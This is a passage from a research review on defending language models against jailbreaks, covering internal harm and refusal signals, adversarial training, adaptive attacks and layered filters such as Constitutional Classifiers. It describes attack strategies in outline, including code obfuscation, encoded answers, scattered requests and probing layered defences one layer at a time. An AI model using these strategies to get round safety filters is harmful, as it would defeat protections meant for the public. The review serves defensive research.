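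GPT-4o could therefore recognise most of these requests as harmful once they were rewritten in an ordinary form, and the same fix worked for both disguises. The model must understand the input well enough to rewrite it, though, and an attacker who knows about this step could try to mislead the model.

### Harm recognised and harm missed

A model may answer a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of recognition and refusal in the activations at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the instruction, requests clustered by whether the model refused them.

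Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at no. A reader of a post about this work on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "no" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply produce the words of a refusal.

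Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, while a separate guard model identified 17.8%. Ball and colleagues had also found that jailbreaks could succeed without reducing the harmfulness signal much. One role-play attack on Qwen 14B succeeded on 96.9% of requests with a relatively small reduction.

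Models that accept images can also recognise harm and still comply. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many of these models' harmful answers contained safety warnings. A single jailbreak direction helped distinguish successful attacks from refused ones across openly harmful requests, requests where only the image was harmful, and adversarial attacks. The evidence that the models recognise harm is strongest for openly harmful requests, because their text is not disguised.

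*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between attack types. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Successful requests that another model had reworded suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, so an active refusal signal does not always produce a refusal. Code obfuscation, which hides a request inside a programming task, suppressed both signals and made the prompts look almost harmless. While the model was writing its answer, both signals returned strongly for the role-play and reworded prompts but only moderately for the obfuscated ones.

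Chua and colleagues used this finding to design one repair for all the attacks. For a harmful prompt, their training method, HARC, adds the penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. Harmless prompts have the opposite penalty, and the method applies the same rule while the model is answering. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

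| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

One repair stopped most attacks of three types without causing much over-refusal. On a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, the Llama model's refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. But code obfuscation remained almost as effective. Chua and colleagues think the training signal was too weak because activations for obfuscated requests are nearly perpendicular to both directions. That explanation is doubtful, since the penalty still pushes perpendicular activations towards the two directions. A likelier reason is that the training data contained few or no obfuscated requests.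 If so, a developer would need to add examples of each new disguise.

Adding preference training, which teaches a model to favour refusals over harmful answers, gave mixed results. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of code obfuscation to 6.0% and of the other attacks to zero, but over-refusal rose to 10.0%. On Qwen, it reduced the success rate of code obfuscation from 34.0% to 19.0%, but raised that of rewording from 14.0% to 35.0%, persuasion from 4.0% to 27.0% and nested fiction from 1.0% to 23.0%. The Qwen results look like the trade-off between attack types in image classifiers, although each figure comes from a single training run. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

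The evidence for a shared weakness mostly concerns how models refuse, while the evidence for separate weaknesses mostly concerns how they recognise harm. Refusal has a common core, so strengthening its link to recognised harm can protect against many attack types. Recognising harm depends more on the form of the request, so a repair for one disguise may not help with another. A single defence for language models can therefore work against several attack types, though not every type. The vision theorems rule out such a defence in their setting.

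The balance between mechanisms also varies by model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) examined the first token of the model's answer under nine transformations, focusing on cases where that token was likely to lead to harm. In Gemma 4, 75.6% of these tokens were not among the model's 100 most likely first tokens for the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% were among the 100 most likely for the plain request but became risky only in the transformed context. The paper presents these categories as observations rather than causes, but they suggest that a fix designed for one model may work less well on another.

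### Compositions that could affect both stages

A composed attack could hide the harm in a request and weaken refusal at the same time. The attacks most likely to do both combine role-play or refusal suppression, which mainly weaken refusal, with an encoding or code obfuscation, which makes harm harder to recognise. The first combination attack of 2023 did this. Professional testers also use such combinations. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and some stack several strategies.

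Compositions of this kind should be especially hard for a defence like HARC to stop. A role-play prompt leaves a harmfulness signal that training can connect to refusal, but an encoding may remove that signal. The model could still detect the harm while writing its answer, unless the answer is encoded too. This may be why encoding both the request and the answer worked much better on GPT-4 in 2023 than encoding only one. The open problems listed by Chua and colleagues include attacks that make both the request and the answer seem harmless to the model.

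By the same reasoning, combining two transformations that act on the same stage should help an attack less. A second role-play framing would weaken a refusal signal that is already weak, and a second encoding may only make the request harder to read. These are predictions, because Chua and colleagues measured activations for individual attacks, not compositions.

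## 2024 to 2026: training language models against many jailbreak types

Chua and colleagues' training method acts on internal signals that researchers had already identified. Most defences use adversarial training on disguised requests without first identifying such signals. The results of this training depend on which disguises the developer includes and how the model then treats harmless requests that look similar.

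### Two forms of adversarial training

Discrete adversarial training uses real prompts as attacks. The developer rewords each harmful request or adds a suffix to it, then trains the model to refuse the result. Finding strong attacks is slow because the search must replace whole tokens instead of adjusting them slightly. R2D2, an early method that trains against suffixes found by such a search, took 16 hours on eight GPUs to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

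The continuous form avoids this search. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the attack adds a small perturbation δ to those numbers:

choose δ to maximise log P(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request x, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. The attack can follow the gradient, so ten steps are enough. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of deeper layers instead. The perturbed embeddings usually match no text, so no user could send them, but developers hope a model that resists them will also resist real attacks.

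*MixAT* compares continuous and discrete training on Zephyr-7B, using 40 harmful requests and seven kinds of test, including the plain request. After continuous training, plain requests and human-written jailbreaks never succeeded, but persuasive rewording worked on 25% of requests, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers worked on 55%. Discrete training on persuasive rewording left nearly the opposite weaknesses. Persuasive rewording then worked on 2.5% of requests and repeated rewriting on 15%, while searched suffixes worked on 55% and human-written jailbreaks on 57.5%.

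The gap probably arises because the two training sets cover different kinds of input. The small neighbourhood around the plain request contains no rewordings. The collection of rewordings contains only fluent sentences, so it doesn't cover suffixes found by search, which are usually gibberish.

### Alternating the two forms or stacking them

A developer can combine the forms in two ways. One is to alternate between them, using reworded prompts in some training batches and perturbed embeddings in others, which is close to the "avg" strategy for images. The other is to stack them by rewording the request first and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings and B(x, ε) the set of small perturbations around x, the two training sets are

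alternating: R(x) ∪ B(x, ε)

stacked: R(x) + B(0, ε)

Alternating training covers the union of two attack types, reworded prompts and perturbed plain requests. Stacked training composes them by perturbing the reworded prompts. The perturbation can be zero, so the stacked set also contains every reworded prompt on its own. By default, half of the batches in stacked training perturb plain requests instead, which covers the rest of the union.

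The next table gives the union success rate over all seven tests, together with over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, union success | Zephyr-7B, over-refusal | Llama 3 8B, union success | Llama 3 8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.2% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| Continuous only | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 51.6% |
| Persuasive rewording only | 77.5% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 15.6% |
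| Alternating | 22.5% | 52.8% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Stacked | 15.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% |

Both combinations did far better against the union than either form alone. There is little sign here of the problem usually seen in image classifiers, where a model trained against several perturbations did worse against a given attack than a model trained only on that attack. On Zephyr, the stacked model resisted persuasive rewording slightly better than the model trained only on that attack. R2D2 still did better against searched suffixes, which never succeeded against it but succeeded on 12.5% of requests to the stacked model. Adding suffixes to a tenth of the training mix reduced that rate to 2.5% and the rate for the union to 7.5%, though training took almost eight times as long.

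The training made the models worse at handling harmless requests. The stacked Llama model refused 60% of the XSTest requests, compared with 2% before training. This problem is not visible in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which fell by less than two points on both models. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation, fell from 61.4 to 54.3 on Zephyr, from 73.3 to 55.6 on Llama 3 8B and from 85.3 to 62.3 on the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

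The gap between stacking and alternating on Zephyr is only three requests out of 40. Repeating the comparison with nine different proportions of reworded prompts gives better evidence, and stacking had the lower union success rate in eight of them. The over-refusal figures are less reliable. Three stacked training runs that differed only in their random seed refused 11.6%, 26.0% and 37.2% of the harmless requests, although all three had the same union success rate. The method also worked unevenly on other models. After stacked training, the union success rate was still 52.5% on Mistral-7B but 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B.

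Stacked training uses an unusual kind of composition, in which the second step requires access to the model's internals. None of the tests deliberately combines two text transformations, such as an encoding and a role-play.

### Composed tactics from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) built training data from combinations of tactics used in real jailbreaks. The researchers collected 16,850 jailbreak prompts from public chatbot logs and had GPT-4 list the individual tactics in each, such as a role-play frame or a choice of writing genre. After merging duplicates, they had about 5,700 tactics. The prompts combined about six tactics on average, though that number depends on how finely GPT-4 divided them.

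To make a training prompt, a language model rewrote a plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters then removed rewrites that had lost the harmful intent. The model applied all the tactics in a single rewrite, which is a looser kind of composition than applying transformations in a fixed order. Jiang and colleagues did the same with harmless requests, producing prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The collection also includes plain harmful and plain harmless requests, and its four parts contain 262,000 examples in total.

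They then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 from each part, and repeated the training with some parts left out. In the table, "lookalikes" are the harmless prompts in jailbreak form, and "outside templates" are human-written jailbreaks from another collection.

| Safety data | Composed jailbreaks, success | Lookalikes, refused | Plain harmful requests, success | Outside templates, success |
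|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| Both plain parts | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 43.7% |
| Both composed parts | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Composed harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

Without harmless examples, the model learned to refuse the jailbreak form itself and turned down more than half of the lookalikes. XSTest, a standard test, would have missed this because its requests are short and plain, so they don't resemble composed jailbreaks. The model trained on both harmful parts refused only 10.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four.

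The harmless examples also seem to have improved protection. Outside templates succeeded 14.0% of the time against the model trained on the full mix and 36.7% of the time against the one trained without harmless data. A model that has seen harmless prompts in the same form as jailbreaks can't identify an attack by its form alone. It has to attend to the request, and that should work better against new disguises. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, if the smaller mixes also contained fewer examples.

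The training did little harm to capability. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. However, the jailbreak tests were not adaptive. The composed jailbreaks came from the same generator and the same pool of tactics as the training data, so the 1.7% is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker with other tactics. The 14.0% on outside templates is a better guide, although those prompts were also fixed.

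### Does the choice of attacks matter?

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against training on many jailbreak types, which the results so far suggest developers should do. Its defence adjusts the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, without changing the model's weights. Training selects a fifth of the heads, and the defence learns to multiply the output of each by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the prompt.

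Trained on only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, the defended models rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks across five chat models and nine sets of test prompts. Drawing the 15 harmful examples equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and searched suffixes raised the average by only 0.14 percentage points, to 96.58%. Over-refusal on XSTest was 10.32% with plain requests alone and 10.08% with the mix, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models. The version trained on the mix scored 57.72% on MMLU, compared with 57.68% for the undefended models.

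This is weaker evidence against variety than it appears. The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the same prompts, so the training only had to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. Six of the nine test sets consist of token strings found by search, and one consists of plain requests. The other two cover human-written jailbreaks and repeated rewriting. No set covers encodings or translation, the types most likely to hide the harm from the model. Obidov and colleagues also did not test compositions as such, although some of the human-written prompts may contain several tactics. By contrast, Llama 2 trained only on plain requests still answered 57.5% of Jiang and colleagues' composed jailbreaks.

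An average over attacks also doesn't show the union success rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. On DeepSeek 7B, repeated rewriting succeeded against the plain-only version on 15.3% of requests. If all nine sets used the same underlying requests, the union success rate was between 15% and 59%.

When trained on five examples from each of three attack families, the same model rejected 72.8% of human-written jailbreaks, although its training data included these. The plain-only version rejected 93.2%. With twenty examples of each family, the model rejected 98.7%, so the 72.8% result is more likely due to a shortage of data than to a conflict between attack types.

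Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found that the choice of training attacks does affect robustness. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to rewrite requests, starting with no jailbreak templates. Its reward multiplied two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for obtaining an answer to the original request, so a rewrite that failed at either received no reward. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites. This reduced its harm score, which also accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, by 43.2% across five attacks absent from its training. When they repeated the procedure with prompts from one existing attack, the score fell by 28.6%, even though that attack was one of the five tests.

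The two defences may differ because adjusting existing attention heads can strengthen a general tendency to refuse, which plain requests are enough to trigger. The model of Markasserithodi and colleagues seems instead to have learned to recognise particular framings. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts but 55.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the refusals clustered around fiction. It answered 96% of the XSTest questions about the privacy of public figures but 16% of those about fictional characters. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

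There is also weak evidence of a trade-off between attack types. After the training, the model refused 77% of translated requests from one collection, down from 92%, but refusals on a second collection rose from 54% to 69%. The drop could mean that protection in other languages really weakened, but with only 100 requests in each collection, it could also be partly chance.

Heavier training on very little data can make a model much less useful. Obidov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train models on the 30 examples from three families. The resulting models rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

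### Adaptive tests

Testing a defence on a fixed set of jailbreaks measures protection only against attackers who do not adapt to it. Real attackers can adapt, and adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues that made this point for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

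*MixAT* shows the size of the effect. Prompts developed by repeated rewriting against undefended Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests when reused on the continuously trained model. The same attack run directly against that model succeeded on 55%. The attacks behind the union rates in the earlier table were also run against each defended model, so they are adaptive to that extent, but they follow standard procedures that were not designed with these defences in mind.

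Obidov and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, suffix search and repeated rewriting, against the version trained on plain requests. The average rejection rate for these two attacks fell from 94.7% with fixed prompts to 85.2% with adaptive ones, so the attacks succeeded nearly three times as often. DeepSeek 7B rejected only 71% to 72%. Obidov and colleagues did not run this test on the version trained on three families, so variety in the training data could matter more against an adaptive attacker than the near-tie on fixed prompts suggests.

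Shah and colleagues compared two training methods on identical data for five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Each example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version. The output-level method trains the model to answer the disguised version as the original model answered the plain one, including the chain of thought. The activation-level method ignores the answer and minimises

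the sum, over layers ℓ and final tokens t, of ‖h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h₀ stands for the activations of the original model and h for those of the model in training. The final tokens are the handful of formatting tokens, about six, between the request and the answer. The method therefore teaches the model to begin its answer in the same internal state whether or not the request is disguised.

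After training on about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless prompts, both methods appeared robust to fixed jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on almost every request to the undefended models, but on almost none to three of the five models with activation-level training. Output-level training was a much less reliable defense. MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the original models' scores, with slightly larger losses for the activation-level method.

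Testing only with fixed attacks can give the wrong ranking of defenses. In prompt-injection experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training and 29.6% after activation-level training. Under an adaptive attack the order reversed, with success rates of 57.4% after output-level training and 37.0% after activation-level training.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also uses 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests to train the model to give both versions the same refusal. Both papers take their disguised versions mainly from one attack family, repeated rewriting, so neither shows how well this training extends to encodings or compositions.

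### Choices for a designer

Developers first have to choose which jailbreak types to train on. Searched suffixes take the most computation to generate, and training on plain requests while perturbing embeddings or adjusting attention heads gives considerable protection against them. Protection against disguises that hide the harm is harder to get without examples. Code obfuscation still worked after the training by Chua and colleagues, and training on English rewrites may have weakened protection against translation. With limited resources, it is therefore probably better to train on one or two types from each mechanism than on many variants of persuasion or role-play. Developers should also keep generating attacks as the model changes. In *MixAT*, when training used attacks generated only once, against the original model, the union success rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25%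 to 55% on Llama 3 8B.

Composed examples look more useful than single ones, provided that the training data also includes plain requests. Stacking usually worked better than alternating, but when every example was stacked on a reworded prompt, plain harmful requests succeeded 7.5% of the time instead of never. The composed data of Jiang and colleagues had the same gap, and plain requests succeeded 20.8% of the time. None of these experiments compares a model trained on single text transformations with one trained on an equal number of examples that pair the same transformations, so the specific benefit of composed text is still unmeasured.

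Harmless training data needs to match the attacks in form as well as in number. Markasserithodi and colleagues used one harmless example for every harmful one in the final stage of training, but took the harmless examples from ordinary instructions, and the trained model refused harmless fiction. Jiang and colleagues used the same ratio, but their harmless examples matched the attacks in form, and their model refused almost no harmless prompts in those forms. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this difference. In a three-dimensional projection of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, jailbreak families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those in XSTest. A developer who adds a new attack type may therefore need to add harmless examples that match it.

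The amount of safety data also matters. Jiang and colleagues found that 2,000 safety examples already helped a great deal, but raising the average rate of appropriate responses above 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. If the trained model still refuses too much, the developer can scale down the learned weight changes by multiplying them by a constant. In *MixAT*, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

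The last choice is what to hold out for testing. Obidov and colleagues count six of their nine test sets as unseen, but five of those six use strings found by search, like the suffixes in the three-family training data. Holding out a whole mechanism, such as every encoding, is a harder and more informative test. Compositions need a separate split. Ten transformations give 90 ordered pairs. If the developer keeps two transformations out of training, 56 pairs use only familiar transformations and 34 include at least one unfamiliar one. Training on some of the 56 and testing on the rest shows whether protection extends to new combinations, while testing on the 34 shows whether it extends to new types. Both groups also need harmless requests in the same forms to check for over-refusal.

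## 2025 and 2026: several layers of defence and how they fail together

A model trained to resist jailbreaks remains vulnerable to attacks that differ too much from its training examples. Developers of the strongest models therefore add other safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the term for the company's mix of model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

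A typical system has four layers of defence. An input filter checks the prompt and can block it before the model answers. The model may refuse to answer because of its safety training. An output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Account-level monitoring checks for suspicious patterns across many requests and can lead the company to restrict a user.

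### Independent and shared failures

Suppose the input filter, the model and the output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they fail on the same attacks, the combined rate is 10%, and two of the layers add nothing. In general,

P(all miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(model complies | input filter missed) × P(output filter misses | both others failed)

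so the value of a layer depends on how well it handles the attacks that have already got past the others.

Even a small class of attacks that no layer recognises can greatly increase the share that gets past every layer. Suppose all three layers always miss the same 1% of attacks, and miss the rest independently at a rate that keeps each layer's total at 10%. The combined miss rate is then 1.07%, more than ten times the rate under full independence. An attacker who discovers that class can use only those attacks and succeed every time, however low the combined rate is.

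False alarms combine differently, because any one layer can block a harmless request. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the system blocks between 1% and 3% of them. An extra layer can therefore increase over-refusal but not reduce it, and its benefit depends on how many of its misses the other layers share.

Account-level monitoring targets attackers who make up for a low success rate with many attempts. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts. It also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most harmful requests in a subject area, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. An Anthropic risk report lists rapid response as another safeguard.

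### One component for each layer

Each layer checks something different, so a composed attack can use a different component against each one. An encoding may hide the request from the input filter, a role-play may weaken the model's refusal, and an instruction to disguise the answer may get it past the output filter. Each component could have a success rate of zero on its own, because the other layers would still stop the attack. Any success of the combined attack would then be due to synergy, which tests on an unprotected model might not reveal.

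Unlike the other layers, an output filter can work without recognising how a request was disguised. If the model decodes the request and answers in plain English, the answer reads much like the answer to a plain request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from Anthropic's input and output filters. The output filters did better on jailbreaks that used unfamiliar transformations than on those that used familiar ones. The paper suggests two reasons. The transformations were new to the input filter but not necessarily to the output filter, and many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse, which may have made them look more suspicious.

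An output filter loses this advantage when the answer is also disguised. It can be trained to decode a standard encoding, but a private code is harder because its key may appear only in the prompt. The answer may then contain no recognisable sign of harm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. Reconstruction attacks hide a harmful request from the input filter by scattering it among harmless-looking parts of a longer text. Output obfuscation disguises the answer to get it past the output filter. Attackers could combine the two to target both filters.

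Such combinations make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but two attacks that combined scattering with disguised answers reduced this to 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this loss, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

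### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built both of the 2025 filters by fine-tuning language models on synthetic data. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They used a model without safety training to write requests and answers for each category, then transformed these examples by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, including combinations of several. They also had a model generate new attacks, and they added harmless text to limit false alarms.

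The input filter is trained to block prompts that set up coded communication, which covers the output filter's blind spot. Using more transformations generally improved the filters at a fixed rate of false alarms. That test varied the number of transformations but did not isolate the effect of composing them.

The output filter estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. By the end of training, its score at token t is

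s_t = max over τ ≤ t of σ(z_τ)

where z_τ is the filter's raw output at token τ and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The score can never fall, which matches how the system works, since it can't resume an answer after stopping it. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the system stopped too late to prevent harmful text from appearing in 1.17% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that obtained answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than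 five questions, and no participant obtained answers to more than six across all their reports. Combining one person's attacks therefore gained little over the best single attack.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use. In most of the successful reports, participants either reworded questions until they looked innocent or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automated grader. One report's apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a fault in the deployment that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

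In a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the input filter to the normal model stopped six out of seven of the remaining attacks, reducing the rate to 2%. Adding the output filter as well stopped three quarters of the rest, reducing it to 0.5%. These figures don't show whether the two filters tend to miss the same attacks, because they don't include the output filter's performance on its own. The success rate was low even without safety training or filters, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many requests to get past the filters.

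A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model alone, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and it required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks composed in the manner of h4rm3l from transformations absent from the training data. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the filters. No single transformation obtained answers to all ten test questions. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to this version.

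Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project needs many correct answers. In their simplified model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker as good as their best participant gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the others. The attacker's chance of completing ten steps is then 7%, compared with 60% if every answer were fully detailed. This calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and an attacker who could retry failed steps would do better.

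### Reading the answer with the prompt

The 2026 successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, reads the two together. Reading the prompt gives the classifier a better chance of interpreting a private code. But text in the prompt that fools the classifier at first may still fool it when it reads the answer, so showing the prompt to an output filter makes its errors more likely to coincide with the input filter's. For this reason, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on layered defences, used output filters that read only the answer.

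Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid attackers and eight questions. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Compute use is relative to the older pair of filters.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attack queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
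|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious jailbreaks per query as the older filters, but the counts of jailbreaks are small. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, which is harder to attribute to chance. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

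No participant found a jailbreak that got either the cascade or the final system to answer all eight questions. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

### Cascades and correlated errors

To save computation, a cascade runs a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. An attack gets through a cascade if either stage misses it, whereas it must get past both of two successive filters. With independent miss rates of 10% per stage, a cascade misses 19% of attacks and two successive filters miss 1%. The first stage of a cascade therefore needs a low threshold for flagging. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to catch the vast majority of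 their known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

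Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and then give each position t the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_t′)

in the loss, where z̄_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can call a harmless beginning harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can stop the whole answer.

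The probe also provides direct evidence about correlated failure. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked much better than either alone, while combining two separate classifiers gave only a modest gain. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them were trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination weights on the test data, which makes the combinations look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

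A probe may still fail on the same attacks as the model's own refusal, because both depend on the same activations. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, code obfuscation suppressed the internal signs of harm, and similar obfuscation could defeat both the probe and the refusal. The separate classifier does not depend on those activations, but it can help only if the probe passes the exchange to it.

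### An attack aimed at the layers

McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline from open models that reduced the success rate of known attacks to 0% on one set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack aimed at its separate layers succeeded on 71%. The test favoured the defence by allowing the pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests. The layers provided some protection because the components of the attack interfered with one another. Against the unprotected model, the composed attack was less successful than a simpler persuasion attack.

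Their main recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request. Suppose one in a hundred candidate components gets past each of three layers. An attacker who knows which layer blocked each request can work on the layers separately and needs about 300 attempts. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to get past all three at once, which takes about a million attempts if the layers are independent.

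A developer can hide which layer blocked a request by making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. Response times can also reveal the layer, so McKenzie and colleagues also suggest running every layer even after one has flagged the request. This uses some of the computation that stopping early would save, and may be hard to combine with a cascade, which skips its most compute-intensive stage on most traffic. Hiding the layer also gives ordinary users less information about why the system refused their requests.

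Attackers can also practise on a similar system, which is harder to prevent. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to restrict access to their filters and avoid releasing closely related ones. Training filters on private data, or starting from unreleased models, should make them less similar to anything an attacker can practise on. These measures all withhold information from attackers but stop short of misleading them.

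### Laboratory reports from 2026

Companies have continued to repair individual layers as attackers break them. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure is for a known technique, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would handle a new one.

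Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily an attacker can use them, and how easy they are to find. A critical jailbreak would be serious on all four measures. Anthropic had found no evidence of one, but did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in an internal test on cyberattacks, in which an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and was told when the safeguards blocked it.

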